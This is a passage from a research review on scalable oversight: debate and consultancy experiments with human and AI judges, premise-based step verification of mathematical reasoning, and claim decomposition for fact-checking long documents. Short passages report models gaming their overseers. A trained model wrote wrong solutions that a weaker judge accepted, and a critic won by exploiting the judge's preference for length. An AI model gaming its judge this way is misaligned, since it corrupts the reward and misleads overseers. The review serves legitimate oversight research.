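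Combining several judgments helped when the relevant evidence was in the transcript. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, a majority vote raised accuracy by four points in debates but slightly lowered it in consultancies. Combining human votes improved accuracy in both, and combining up to six people's judgments, weighted by their confidence, raised debate accuracy from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. Many individual errors therefore did not come from a complete lack of evidence.

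### Stronger debaters and weaker judges

If an AI system learns to win debates, its judges should become more accurate. Khan and colleagues found that judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when advisers in consultancies were more persuasive. This tested the effect of training only indirectly, because they made models more persuasive by choosing among their answers, not by training them to debate.

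Two other projects did train debaters on QuALITY. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training a Claude 2 model to argue both sides, in single statements without replies, while a second model learned to judge them. On 500 questions held back from training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67 percent, even after training on the same questions. A judge could apparently answer many questions in this broader set from the wording of the answers or general knowledge, so 78 percent accuracy means less than it would if the judge had started at chance.

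In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were also more accurate when the debaters were stronger. One comparison separates the effect of training from the effect of seeing both sides. Two models each made one statement, with no chance to reply. The format was the same whether the models had been trained as debaters, to beat an opponent, or as advisers. Judges were more accurate with the models trained as debaters.

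These results provide little evidence about judges who are less able than the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) varied both the judges' context and their skill. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro debated and four models judged, ranging from Gemini 1.5 Pro itself to the much weaker Gemma 7B. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, everyone had the same information.

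When the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat both consultancy and answering without help for every judge except Gemma 7B. But all four judges did better with the article than with debate, including the weakest, whose debates came from a stronger model. This suggests that debate is a poor substitute for reading the whole text when a checker can read it.

When there was no hidden article, debate helped little or not at all. It helped GPT-3.5 somewhat, made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when it judged copies of itself. This suggests that much of the gain in the hidden-article tasks probably came from debaters passing on information from the article. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the advisers in consultancy could also pass on information, yet debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task.

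Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI systems. The judges believed a wrong choice about as readily as a right one. In the corresponding debates, they rejected wrong choices much more often, but also rejected right ones somewhat more often.

### Experiments with current models

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) also reports a large effect of hiding the text. The same AI judges checked answers with and without the source material, and there was no debate. Each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty claims it flagged and the share of sound claims it passed, so 0.5 is chance. On one collection of claims, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the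 cheapest, the worst judge with the source did far better than the best without it.

In one example, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of prices per square foot. As with the report that a contract contains no termination right, nothing in the answer itself showed that it was wrong.

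Judges given only the most relevant 11 percent of the source still found 98 percent of the faults they found with all of it, but someone or something with access to the whole source still has to pick out that part. Judges checking summaries of news articles did no better with a correct reference summary than with no source at all. When they had both the article and the reference summary, they lost most of the precision they had gained from the article, perhaps because they objected to harmless differences between the reference summary and the one they were checking.

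Acting on a check made without the necessary context can also make work worse. In a test of instruction following, a system's first answers met 84 percent of the requirements. After the system revised them using reports from a judge that had not seen the task, they met 70 percent. When the system was told only to revise, with no report, its answers met 87 percent. In a further test, reports from a judge that saw the user's request but not the specific requirements were almost as harmful.

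Most recent debate experiments have studied differences in skill rather than in access to the text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the weaker judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer but has difficulty telling whether the answer is right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues gave their judge the same access to mathematics problems and solutions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic.

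The critic needed a 150-word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The judge already had the full problem and solution, so more context might not have prevented this. The limit did prevent it, but also stopped the critic from fully explaining some faults.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers five experiments in which human judges made 507 judgments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, or a single copy argued for one answer as a consultant. The debaters relied on what they already knew, not on a text hidden from the judges, so the design mixes differences in knowledge with differences in skill. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3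 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it, but did not improve with consultancy.

That is a real gain, but the judges still scored well below the 84 and 88 percent in the story experiments. The questions and participants were different, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Two likely reasons for the gap are that judges in the story experiments could rely on verified quotes and had no earlier opinion to give up. Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which was not a statistically significant change.

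People can also misjudge answers when the information they need is available. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 non-experts to check GPT-4's answers to questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants knew that the answers were usually but not always right. They saw each answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong.

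Several participants explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the answer. This was weak evidence because they didn't know where to look. A judge in a debate can infer more from an opponent's silence, since the opponent knows the subject and wants to find a fault. The participants were right about 74 percent of the time, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75 percent of the time, so the participants would have done about as well by accepting every answer without checking.

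Recchia and colleagues had tried short debates in a smaller preliminary experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. Participants who could chat with the model were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for those who also read one argument for each answer and 75 percent for the model alone. In the main experiment, half the participants instead received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The lists did not make them more accurate. Experts who looked at the lists for the answers GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39 percent of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

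## Checking a reasoning step against its premises alone

In most of the experiments with hidden texts, judges did better when they could read more of the text. But in written-out reasoning, each step usually relies on only a few earlier ones, and seeing the others may make a checker less accurate.

Steps are worth checking because a right answer can come from bad reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students read AI-written solutions to 146 competition problems. The final answer was right in 80 percent of the solutions, but the reasoning was sound in only 40 percent.

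### Finding the premises and combining the verdicts

Suppose an AI system writes a solution in numbered steps. For each step, a model first finds the *premises*, the earlier statements the step directly relies on. A checker then receives only the step and its premises, and judges whether the step follows. Finally, a program combines the verdicts by following the links between steps.

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises exactly. Let $\mathcal P_i$ be a set of steps that come before step $s_i$, and let $F(s_i\mid\mathcal P_i)$ be 1 if a checker can verify $s_i$ from that set alone, and 0 otherwise. Then $\mathcal P_i$ is a minimal premise set if

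$$F(s_i\mid\mathcal P_i)=1\quad\text{and}\quad F(s_i\mid\mathcal P_i\setminus\{s_j\})=0\ \text{ for every } s_j\in\mathcal P_i.$$

A step's premises are enough to check it, but not if any one of them is missing. The problem counts as step 0, so it can also be a premise. A premise set resembles a certificate, except that a premise may be false, whereas a certificate consists of facts from the input.

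For example, a shop buys 12 boxes of 8 mugs at £20 a box. Six mugs break, and the shop sells the rest for £5 each. What is its profit? Here is a solution with a mistake in the first step:

| Step | Premises | Verdict on the step alone | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 × 8 = 92 mugs bought | problem | wrong | error |
| 2. 92 − 6 = 86 mugs sold | problem, step 1 | follows | accumulation error |
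| 3. 86 × £5 = £430 in sales | problem, step 2 | follows | accumulation error |
| 4. 12 × £20 = £240 in costs | problem | follows | correct |
| 5. £430 − £240 = £190 profit | steps 3 and 4 | follows | accumulation error |

The algorithm prompts a model twice for each step. The first prompt contains only the step, and the model checks whether its arithmetic is right. The second adds the problem and the premises, and the model checks whether the step follows from them. Step 1 fails because 12 × 8 is 96. The other four steps pass, including the one that gives the final answer as £190 instead of £210.

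Steps 2, 3 and 5 contain no new mistakes, but they build on the one in step 1. Mukherjee and colleagues call these *accumulation errors*. The program finds them by marking every step that passed its own check but depends, directly or through other steps, on one that failed. Someone repairing the solution can keep step 4 because it does not depend on step 1.

A checker who sees only that 86 mugs at £5 bring in £430 cannot know that 86 is wrong. In the experiments, the checker also saw the problem, so it could have recalculated the number of mugs, but it was told to assume that the premises were correct. Accumulation errors, where a step's only fault is a mistake inherited from an earlier step, are common. The solutions that Mukherjee and colleagues collected contained 741 of them, compared with 764 steps that had a mistake of their own.

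A checker can also treat doubtful premises differently. The method of You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, judges each step using only premises that have already passed. In the mug example, step 2 would lose the 92 and have nothing to subtract from. On very long artificial chains, this method detected inherited errors with an F1 score of 90.3 percent, an improvement of 27.6 points. (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are right.)

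The *DATUM* system (2026) checks reasoning about places by recomputing every statement from the original records, such as coordinates, and never from values given in other statements. This also separates inherited errors from new ones, but each check needs the original data.

### Accuracy with premises only

Mukherjee and colleagues tested their method on 607 solutions to mathematics problems. Some reached the right answer, some reached a wrong one, and others were correct solutions into which GPT-4o had inserted a mistake. OpenAI's o1-preview model labelled the premises and errors. When two of the researchers checked 71 samples, they disagreed with four of its premise labels and five of its error labels.

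In the comparison condition, the checker saw the problem and every earlier step, and had to decide for itself whether a step was correct, wrong or an accumulation error. These are the percentages of steps that two models classified correctly on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems:

| Checker and solutions | All earlier steps | Premises only |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, all solutions | 68.5 | 79.8 |
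| GPT-4o, correct solutions | 98.3 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o, solutions with a wrong answer | 53.8 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all solutions | 58.6 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct solutions | 91.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, solutions with a wrong answer | 48.9 | 54.6 |

When given only the premises, GPT-4o gained 11 points overall. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, also gained overall but began to reject many correct steps. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama's overall score fell from 60.2 to 54.9 percent. GPT-4o also rejected more correct steps on the three other problem sets, where its accuracy on correct solutions fell by about 7 to 9 points.

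Missing premises explain only part of Llama's false rejects. Even with the premises that o1-preview had identified, its accuracy on correct GSM8K solutions was only 74.6 percent. The way the program combines verdicts probably exaggerated the drop in accuracy. If a checker wrongly rejects step 1 of a correct solution to the mug problem, the program then labels steps 2, 3 and 5 as accumulation errors, so one mistake produces four wrong labels.

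The high scores with full context also overstate how well the models check, because a checker that passes nearly everything will do well on correct solutions. Given all earlier steps, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 100 percent on correct GSM8K solutions but only 41 percent on those with a wrong answer.

GPT-4o's gains on the wrong solutions came mostly from identifying more accumulation errors. It identified 13 percent of them with full context and 45 percent with the premise-based method. For steps with a mistake of their own, the figure rose only from 48 to 55 percent. The program identifies accumulation errors from the links, and it could do the same with verdicts from a checker that had seen every earlier step. Most of the gain on accumulation errors may therefore come from tracing the links rather than from showing the checker less context. The 7-point gain on steps with their own mistakes also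 has another possible cause, since the premise-based method asked two narrow questions instead of one broad one.

### Distraction, effort and the size of the piece

Evidence suggests that extra context can do harm. Mukherjee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that irrelevant sentences in a word problem make models less accurate. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems in mathematics, reports "context contamination", in which a model that has just written a proof tends to accept its own arguments when it checks them in the same session. In a fresh session, the same model could not see its earlier reasoning but still often missed its own subtle mistakes, so hiding context cannot fix a weakness that the producer and checker share.

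The largest effect comes from a task where each step contains everything the checker needs. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built triangles of numbers by starting with a row of four-digit numbers and adding each neighbouring pair to make the next row, until one number remained. In half the triangles, they changed one digit of one sum. A model then checked either the whole calculation at once or one addition at a time, seeing only the two numbers and their claimed sum.

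The score was the harmonic mean of the percentage of correct triangles that the model passed and the percentage of faulty triangles in which it located the first error. On triangles with two starting numbers, which require one addition, Qwen2.5-72B scored about 99 whether it checked the whole triangle at once or each addition separately. On triangles with eight starting numbers, which require 28 additions, it scored 49.5 when checking everything at once and 98.1 when checking each addition separately.

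A correct triangle fails if the model wrongly rejects even one of its 28 additions, so a score of 98.1 means the model wrongly rejected at most about one addition in 700. With a less reliable checker, splitting the work can lead to many correct solutions being rejected. If a checker wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 63 percent of correct 100-step solutions.

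The triangle experiment also varied how much work the model did. In Fang and colleagues' figures for a smaller model from the same family, separate checks of 500 triangles produced 18 times as much text as single checks of the whole. A single check averaged about 150 tokens (word fragments), which leaves little room to redo many four-digit additions. The model may have failed because it skipped most of the work, not because the other numbers distracted it.

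Guo and colleagues came closer to separating these causes. Their checker judged one step at a time but could see the whole solution, including the later steps. With the same basic instructions, judging step by step raised the F1 score for identifying faulty solutions from 52.9 to 57.6 for QwQ-32B, from 60.8 to 68.6 for o1-mini, and from 62.8 to 71.6 for Qwen3-32B, but lowered it from 75.9 to 73.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Since three of the four models improved with nothing hidden from them, asking about one step at a time seems to help by itself, perhaps because it makes the model work through each step.

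### Premises or all earlier paragraphs

For ordinary written solutions, Fang and colleagues stopped limiting the checker to minimal premises. It judged one paragraph at a time, given the problem and all the earlier paragraphs, which had already passed. It stopped at the first paragraph it rejected, so it never reached any accumulation errors. The researchers tested it on ProcessBench, a collection of AI-written solutions in which people have marked the first mistake, and scored it the same way as with the triangles.

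| Checker and problems | Whole solution at once | Premises only | All earlier paragraphs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 47.3 | 47.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 75.6 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 34.6 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH | 60.7 | 66.5 | 75.2 |

In one example, a man buys snowshoes for six dogs at $12 a pair. The solution counts 24 legs, then says he needs 24 pairs because each pair is for one leg. The model accepted this step when it checked the whole solution, but rejected it when asked to judge only that paragraph, with the earlier ones in view. Anyone who thinks about the word "pair" can see the mistake, so the checker mainly needed to read the sentence carefully.

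Fang and colleagues attribute their advantage over the premise-only method to the difficulty of extracting premises from loosely written text, but this can't fully explain it. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, replacing the premises found by Qwen 2.5 72B with those from o1-preview made no difference on GSM8K and added only about 2 points on MATH. Both effects are smaller than the gaps of 6 and 9 points in the table.

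The comparison also has two weaknesses. The size of the pieces being checked changed along with the context, from single steps to paragraphs. Fang and colleagues also did not run the premise-only method, because its code was not available. They took its figures from a public rebuttal by the method's developers, so prompts and other details may have differed. The results show that a checker can be given all the earlier paragraphs without being overwhelmed, but they do not show how much context is best.

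### The premise finder reads the whole chain

The checker in the premise-only method can ignore most of a solution because another model, the premise finder, has already read it. To find the premises of step 100, the premise finder reads the problem and all 99 earlier steps. For a solution of 150 steps, it reads 11,175 earlier steps in total, counting repeats. This is another case of selection, in which the premise finder needs the broad context instead of the checker.

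Mukherjee and colleagues also tried finding premises with less context by asking about one pair of steps at a time. On correct GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o then found 99 percent of the premises, up from 94 percent, but only 75 percent of the steps it listed were premises, down from 89 percent. It often listed steps that mattered only indirectly. In the mug example, it might list the number of mugs bought as a premise of the sales figure in step 3, which uses only the number sold. It also missed more premises on solutions with an inserted mistake. A model apparently needs the steps in between to tell a direct link from an indirect one.

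Newer work still uses a model with the full solution to find the premises. For *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro received each problem and its complete solution, and listed a minimal set of premises for each step. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out that a single wrong link can matter a great deal where several lines of reasoning meet. In the mug problem, the profit in step 5 depends on both sales and costs. If the premise finder linked step 5 only to the costs, the program would not detect that the step inherits the mistake in step 1.

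A premise finder for a single-step check needs less trust than someone who picks clauses from a contract, where leaving out the amendment makes a wrong report look right. In strict deduction, a conclusion that follows from some statements still follows when more are added. So if a step does not follow from all the earlier steps together, it does not follow from any selection of them. If the checker reasons correctly and the premises are copied faithfully, the only mistake that leaving out a premise can cause is rejecting a valid step.

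### Longer proofs and newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are now old models, and most of the solutions they checked had fewer than ten steps. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on much longer proofs with GPT-5.4 mini. The model first rewrites a proof as modules, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. It then checks each module separately. If a module uses an earlier result, the model gets that result's premises and conclusion, but not its proof.

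One module in a proof for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad relied on an earlier result that a set $S$ cannot contain both a number $d$ and its negative $-d$. The module used this result as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in $S$ have the same sign. That does not follow, since the set $\{1, -2\}$ meets the first condition but not the second. The checker needed only the statement of the earlier result to find the mistake.

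Barkallah and colleagues prove that the context needed for each check does not have to grow with the length of the proof if the proof is split into short modules that each use only a few others. Definitions must also be easy to recover. For example, a module inside a section that begins "let $S$ be a vector space" must have only a short chain of such assumptions above it. The number of checks still grows with the proof. The model that rewrites the proof into modules also has to read all of it, and may change its meaning. To limit such changes, the model can compare its version with the original and repair the differences.

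On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, this modular method and a direct check of the original proof both found about 90 percent of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with 109 known errors, it also found considerably more of the errors than the direct check did. These results fit the idea that narrow checks help most when the full text is long, though the modular method also does more work on each proof.

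Some recent models can handle whole proofs well. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a checker had to look up numbered lemmas and premises from earlier in the proof. When models had to locate the mistake in an incorrect proof, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 93 to 75 percent, and GPT-5.2's fell to 64 percent. The two best Gemini models were barely affected. The benefit of hiding context probably depends on the model as well as the length of the proof.

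Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, used Mukherjee and colleagues' premise finder with GPT-5 on 13 long reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before it answers. These traces contain false starts, doubts and corrections, which make it harder to tell what a step relies on. The researchers' system turned each step and its premises into logical formulas for a solver to test, and looked up factual claims on the web. It found 80 percent of the wrong sentences, compared with 66 percent when GPT-5 gave a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence. But only 31 percent of the sentences it flagged were wrong, compared with 43 percent for the yes-or-no verdicts. Chen and colleagues accepted the extra false alarms because they wanted a person to review the flagged sentences. The solver rejected any step with a small gap or an unstated assumption, which probably caused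 some of the false alarms.

### Premises that nobody wrote down

Unstated assumptions are hard for a checker that sees only one step. Suppose a solution to the mug problem correctly finds that the shop bought 96 mugs and that 90 survived, but then says, "96 mugs at £5 each bring in £480". A premise finder that looks for what this step relies on will list the 96 but may leave out the 90, because the step ignores it. The step also relies on the unstated assumption that the shop sold every mug. A checker will pass the step unless it is strict enough to reject it for that assumption.

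If the checker could see the rest of the solution, it could accept the assumption when the other steps support it and reject it when they contradict it. Without that context, a strict checker wrongly rejects steps where the assumption is harmless, and a lenient one wrongly accepts steps where it is harmful.

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing context by checking every step against a common list of rules. Suppose a robot at square (2, 2) must never enter square (2, 3), and its plan contains the step "move north to (2, 3)". The new position follows from the old one and the direction of travel, so a checker given only those premises would accept the step. *VeryTrace* also checks the robot's position after every step against all the rules in the problem, so it rejects the step.

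A model lists the rules from the problem alone, before it sees the solution. Zhong and colleagues feared that a model that had seen the solution might leave out a rule the solution broke. When they let one model read both at once, success on robot-planning tasks fell from 94.7 to 88.4 percent, and correct answers on 30 competition problems fell from 27 to 26. Reading both at once worked slightly better on questions about family relationships, which have few explicit rules.

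The rest of *VeryTrace* combines narrow and broad checks. Each step lists its premises, a program carries out the calculations, and a model checks the other inferences against their premises. The model then checks whether the final answer follows from the problem's facts and rules and all the intermediate claims. This last check is necessary because every step can be sound even when the solution answers the wrong question.

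On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the system passed 9.7 percent of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4 percent of correct ones. When Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking used the system's error reports to revise its solutions to the 30 competition problems, up to five times each, correct answers rose from 25 to 27.

Experts leave many assumptions unstated in research mathematics. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested an AI agent on 21 research-level proofs whose correctness experts had already judged. For each step, the agent had to write out the argument in more detail and list the minimum premises the step relied on, separating statements in the proof from results found elsewhere. Each outside result needed a proof or a precise citation. The agent accepted a proof only if every step passed.

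A model that judged each proof as a whole rejected eight of the ten invalid proofs. The two it passed made false mathematics look rigorous, in areas where the model had limited knowledge. The step-by-step agent rejected all ten, but it also failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs. One of these concerned a subgroup of a certain kind of group, which specialists assume to be "linear" (roughly, representable by matrices) without saying so. The agent lacked knowledge of this convention and would not add the assumption, so it could not complete the step.

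Showing the agent more of the proof would not have helped, because the convention appears nowhere in it. Models that judge complete proofs can also be too strict. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all because it was too strict, and still accepted 112 invalid ones. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

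## Checking claims about long documents one passage at a time

Each step in a written-out argument usually relies on a few earlier statements that someone can list, but a report about a long document might rely on any page of it. To check such a report, a model usually splits it into single claims, rewrites each one to make sense alone, searches for relevant passages, and judges the claim against them. A program then combines the verdicts. The model may be given only one sentence and a few passages when it judges a claim, so the earlier stages must keep any context the claim needs.

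### Splitting a text into claims

Splitting a long claim into parts can help because a checker may overlook one false part. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh the evidence against a third, so a model accepts the whole claim. The model is more likely to notice the contradiction if it judges the third part separately.

But splitting a claim into parts may lose some of its meaning. If a report states that sales fell because a factory closed, the split claims are "sales fell" and "a factory closed". Both can be true even if sales fell for another reason, so checking them separately doesn't test the causal link. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) lists lost relationships of this kind among the errors that splitting introduces, along with vague references, repetition and changes of meaning. In one example, the text described what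 the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, would depend on. One method turned part of this into "One factor is its performance in combat situations", without mentioning what it was a factor in. Another method omitted the passage.

Hu and colleagues compared several checkers with and without splitting. The table gives the average of their accuracy on supported texts and their accuracy on unsupported texts, in percent, so 50 is chance. Coarse splitting produced about three claims from each Wikipedia claim and five from each ChatGPT answer, while fine splitting produced about four and nine.

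| Checker and texts | No splitting | Coarse splitting | Fine splitting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlignScore, Wikipedia claims | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| MiniCheck, Wikipedia claims | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| MiniCheck, ChatGPT answers | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, ChatGPT answers | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

Fine splitting raised the score of AlignScore, a weak checker, by 2 points on the Wikipedia claims but lowered MiniCheck's by 9. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off. Simple claims are easier to judge, which helps weak checkers most, but every extra claim is another chance for a splitting error or a bad search. Many of the splitting errors could be fixed. When a model reviewed the finely split ChatGPT answers and revised the faulty claims, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 57.9 to 67.0 percent, slightly above its score without splitting.

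*MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but cost two to four times as much. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that splitting made checks of claims about numbers less accurate, mainly because some sub-questions led the model away from the main point to side issues.

### Rewriting a claim so that it stands alone

A company history might read: "Peter Lund joined the board in 1998. In 2003 the auditors questioned the accounts. He resigned that year." Nobody can check the last sentence alone, because it gives neither the man's name nor the year. It has to be rewritten as something like "Peter Lund resigned from the company's board in 2003", with the company's name filled in. To do that, a model has to read the earlier sentences and decide that "that year" means 2003. If it picks 1998, a correct statement will fail the check, and a checker who sees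 only the rewritten claim will not know why.

It is also hard to decide how much context to add to a claim. If another Peter Lund resigned from a different post in 2003, a claim with only the name and the year might match a document about the wrong man. But if the claim also mentions that Lund joined the board in 1998, a newspaper article that reports only his resignation no longer supports all of it. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) propose that a claim should mean the same thing alone as it did in the text, and that the best wording that meets this condition is the one the most documents would support.

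They tested rewriting on 726 claims from AI-written biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. The checker was right about 68.7 percent of the original claims and between 73.4 and 76.2 percent of the rewritten ones, depending on the rewriting method. It did much worse on claims that the evidence did not support, rejecting only 22.4 percent of them before rewriting and at most 38.8 percent afterwards.

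In another test, Gunjal and Durrett looked for rewritten claims that had gained an unnecessary fact, which could make a correct claim fail. They found this in 1.7 to 9.6 percent of claims, depending on the method. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about a compilation album. A document that gave the release date without mentioning that the album was a compilation would not be enough to support the new claim.

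Rewriting claims can considerably change how many of them a checker accepts. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, checked biographies written by 12 language models against Wikipedia. The checker found support for 33 percent of the claims split from the biographies, and for 46 percent after a model had rewritten them. These totals do not show which verdicts were right, but individual cases show that both versions can mislead the checker. It wrongly accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper", then rejected the claim once it named the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones and Wesleyan University. It correctly accepted "He began his wrestling career", about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, but rejected the rewritten version because the model had added another wrestler's name as his real one. The checker got both cases right when Wanner and colleagues gave it both versions and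 asked it to judge only the short one, using the longer one as context.

It can be hard to tell from a claim whether important context is missing. Suppose John Smith was talking about electric vehicles on a podcast, and the claim given to a checker is "John Smith supports government regulations." The claim seems complete, but the checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of health care and reject it. To measure how often such omissions matter, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, had a model add as much context as possible to each claim, searched the web separately for the short and long versions, and compared the verdicts.

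With their own method of extracting claims, the verdict changed for about 12 percent of claims. Some of this may be chance, since the two searches could return different pages. For another 7 to 8 percent, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short one did not support the long one. For example, the original sentence might call Miller the architect of an immigration policy. A checker might correctly accept the short version, "Miller has been described as an architect", but base its verdict on a page about a different man who designs buildings.

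Metropolitansky and Larson's method does not split a sentence into claims if its meaning is still unclear from the surrounding text. This avoids wrong guesses but leaves those parts of the report unchecked.

### Passages that are true but not enough

Checking even a well-written claim requires the right passages. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. People read news articles about each rumour, marked the sentences that settled each smaller claim, and judged whether that claim was true. A model then judged the whole rumour.

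| What the model received | F1 score |
|---|---:|
| The rumour and all the evidence, without splitting | 0.564 |
| Small claims with human verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Small claims with human verdicts and only the marked sentences | 0.627 |
| Small claims with only the marked sentences, no verdicts | 0.549 |

Splitting claims clearly helped only when people had both picked out the evidence and judged the smaller claims. Those people had read the articles, so they had already done much of the work that needed broad context. On a larger collection without such help, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

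A passage can also support a claim when read alone and still mislead, as the quotes about activists did in Ought's film-review experiment. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) classifies this separately, as support defeated by context the checker does not see, and acknowledges that its method does not solve the problem.

The problem can arise even if someone checks every passage. Suppose the claim is that a supplier may end a contract without notice. One checker reads clause 41 and reports that it supports the claim. Another reads page 280, which contains the amendment "Clause 41 no longer applies". That page mentions neither suppliers nor notice, so the second checker reports that it has no bearing on the claim. Both checkers judged their own passages correctly, but the program that combines their verdicts finds one passage in favour and none against, so it accepts the claim.

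Combining verdicts on the parts of a claim is difficult too. If every part must pass, false rejections add up, as they do when a checker judges a long solution step by step. Hu and colleagues instead took the harmonic mean of the scores, an average that gives extra weight to low ones, and accepted anything above 0.5. Under that rule, a claim whose parts score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.6 and passes. The program has only the scores, which don't show whether the weak part is a minor detail or the main point.

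### Reading the whole text after the passages

One remedy is to check each claim against single passages and then against the whole text. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for answers a model has written from a set of documents. They call the approach *retromorphic testing*. One program writes an answer from the documents, and a second works backwards from the answer to check whether each claim has a source in the documents. The method doesn't need a reference answer, which is useful when many different answers would be acceptable.

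In their example, a user asks about the rules for a free trial, and the documents contain four relevant sentences:

1. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension.
2. Only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity first.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
4. Users who qualify may request one extension of seven days.

The system splits the answer into five claims and compares each with overlapping passages, here two sentences long. These are the results for four of them:

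| Claim in the answer | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | contradicted | contradicted | no evidence | contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | no evidence | supported | supported | supported |
| Verified new users can get one seven-day extension | no evidence | no evidence | no evidence | supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | no evidence | no evidence | no evidence | no evidence |

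The claims about the extension and the email support look the same after the passage checks. The extension claim is true, but it depends on sentences 1, 2 and 4, which never appear together in one passage. In the last step, a model reads the whole text and judges each claim again, using the earlier verdict only as a hint about where to look. If any claim is contradicted or has no evidence, the system flags the whole answer.

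In the experiments, passages were 25 sentences long and GPT-4o mini did the checking. On a set of 408 answers and summaries, adding the whole-text step raised the share of faulty ones caught from 65.5 to 71.8 percent and the F1 score from 0.740 to 0.776. On a larger set of 2,675, the step raised the share caught from 88.1 to 92.0 percent but also caused more false alarms, and F1 stayed at 0.845.

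In the experiments, the last step mainly caught more faulty answers, so it must have overturned some claims that a single passage had seemed to support. The model may have found text elsewhere that changed the meaning, as with clause 41, or it may have benefited from checking the claim a second time. The free-trial example does not explain this gain, because there reading the whole text confirms a true claim, which should reduce false alarms.

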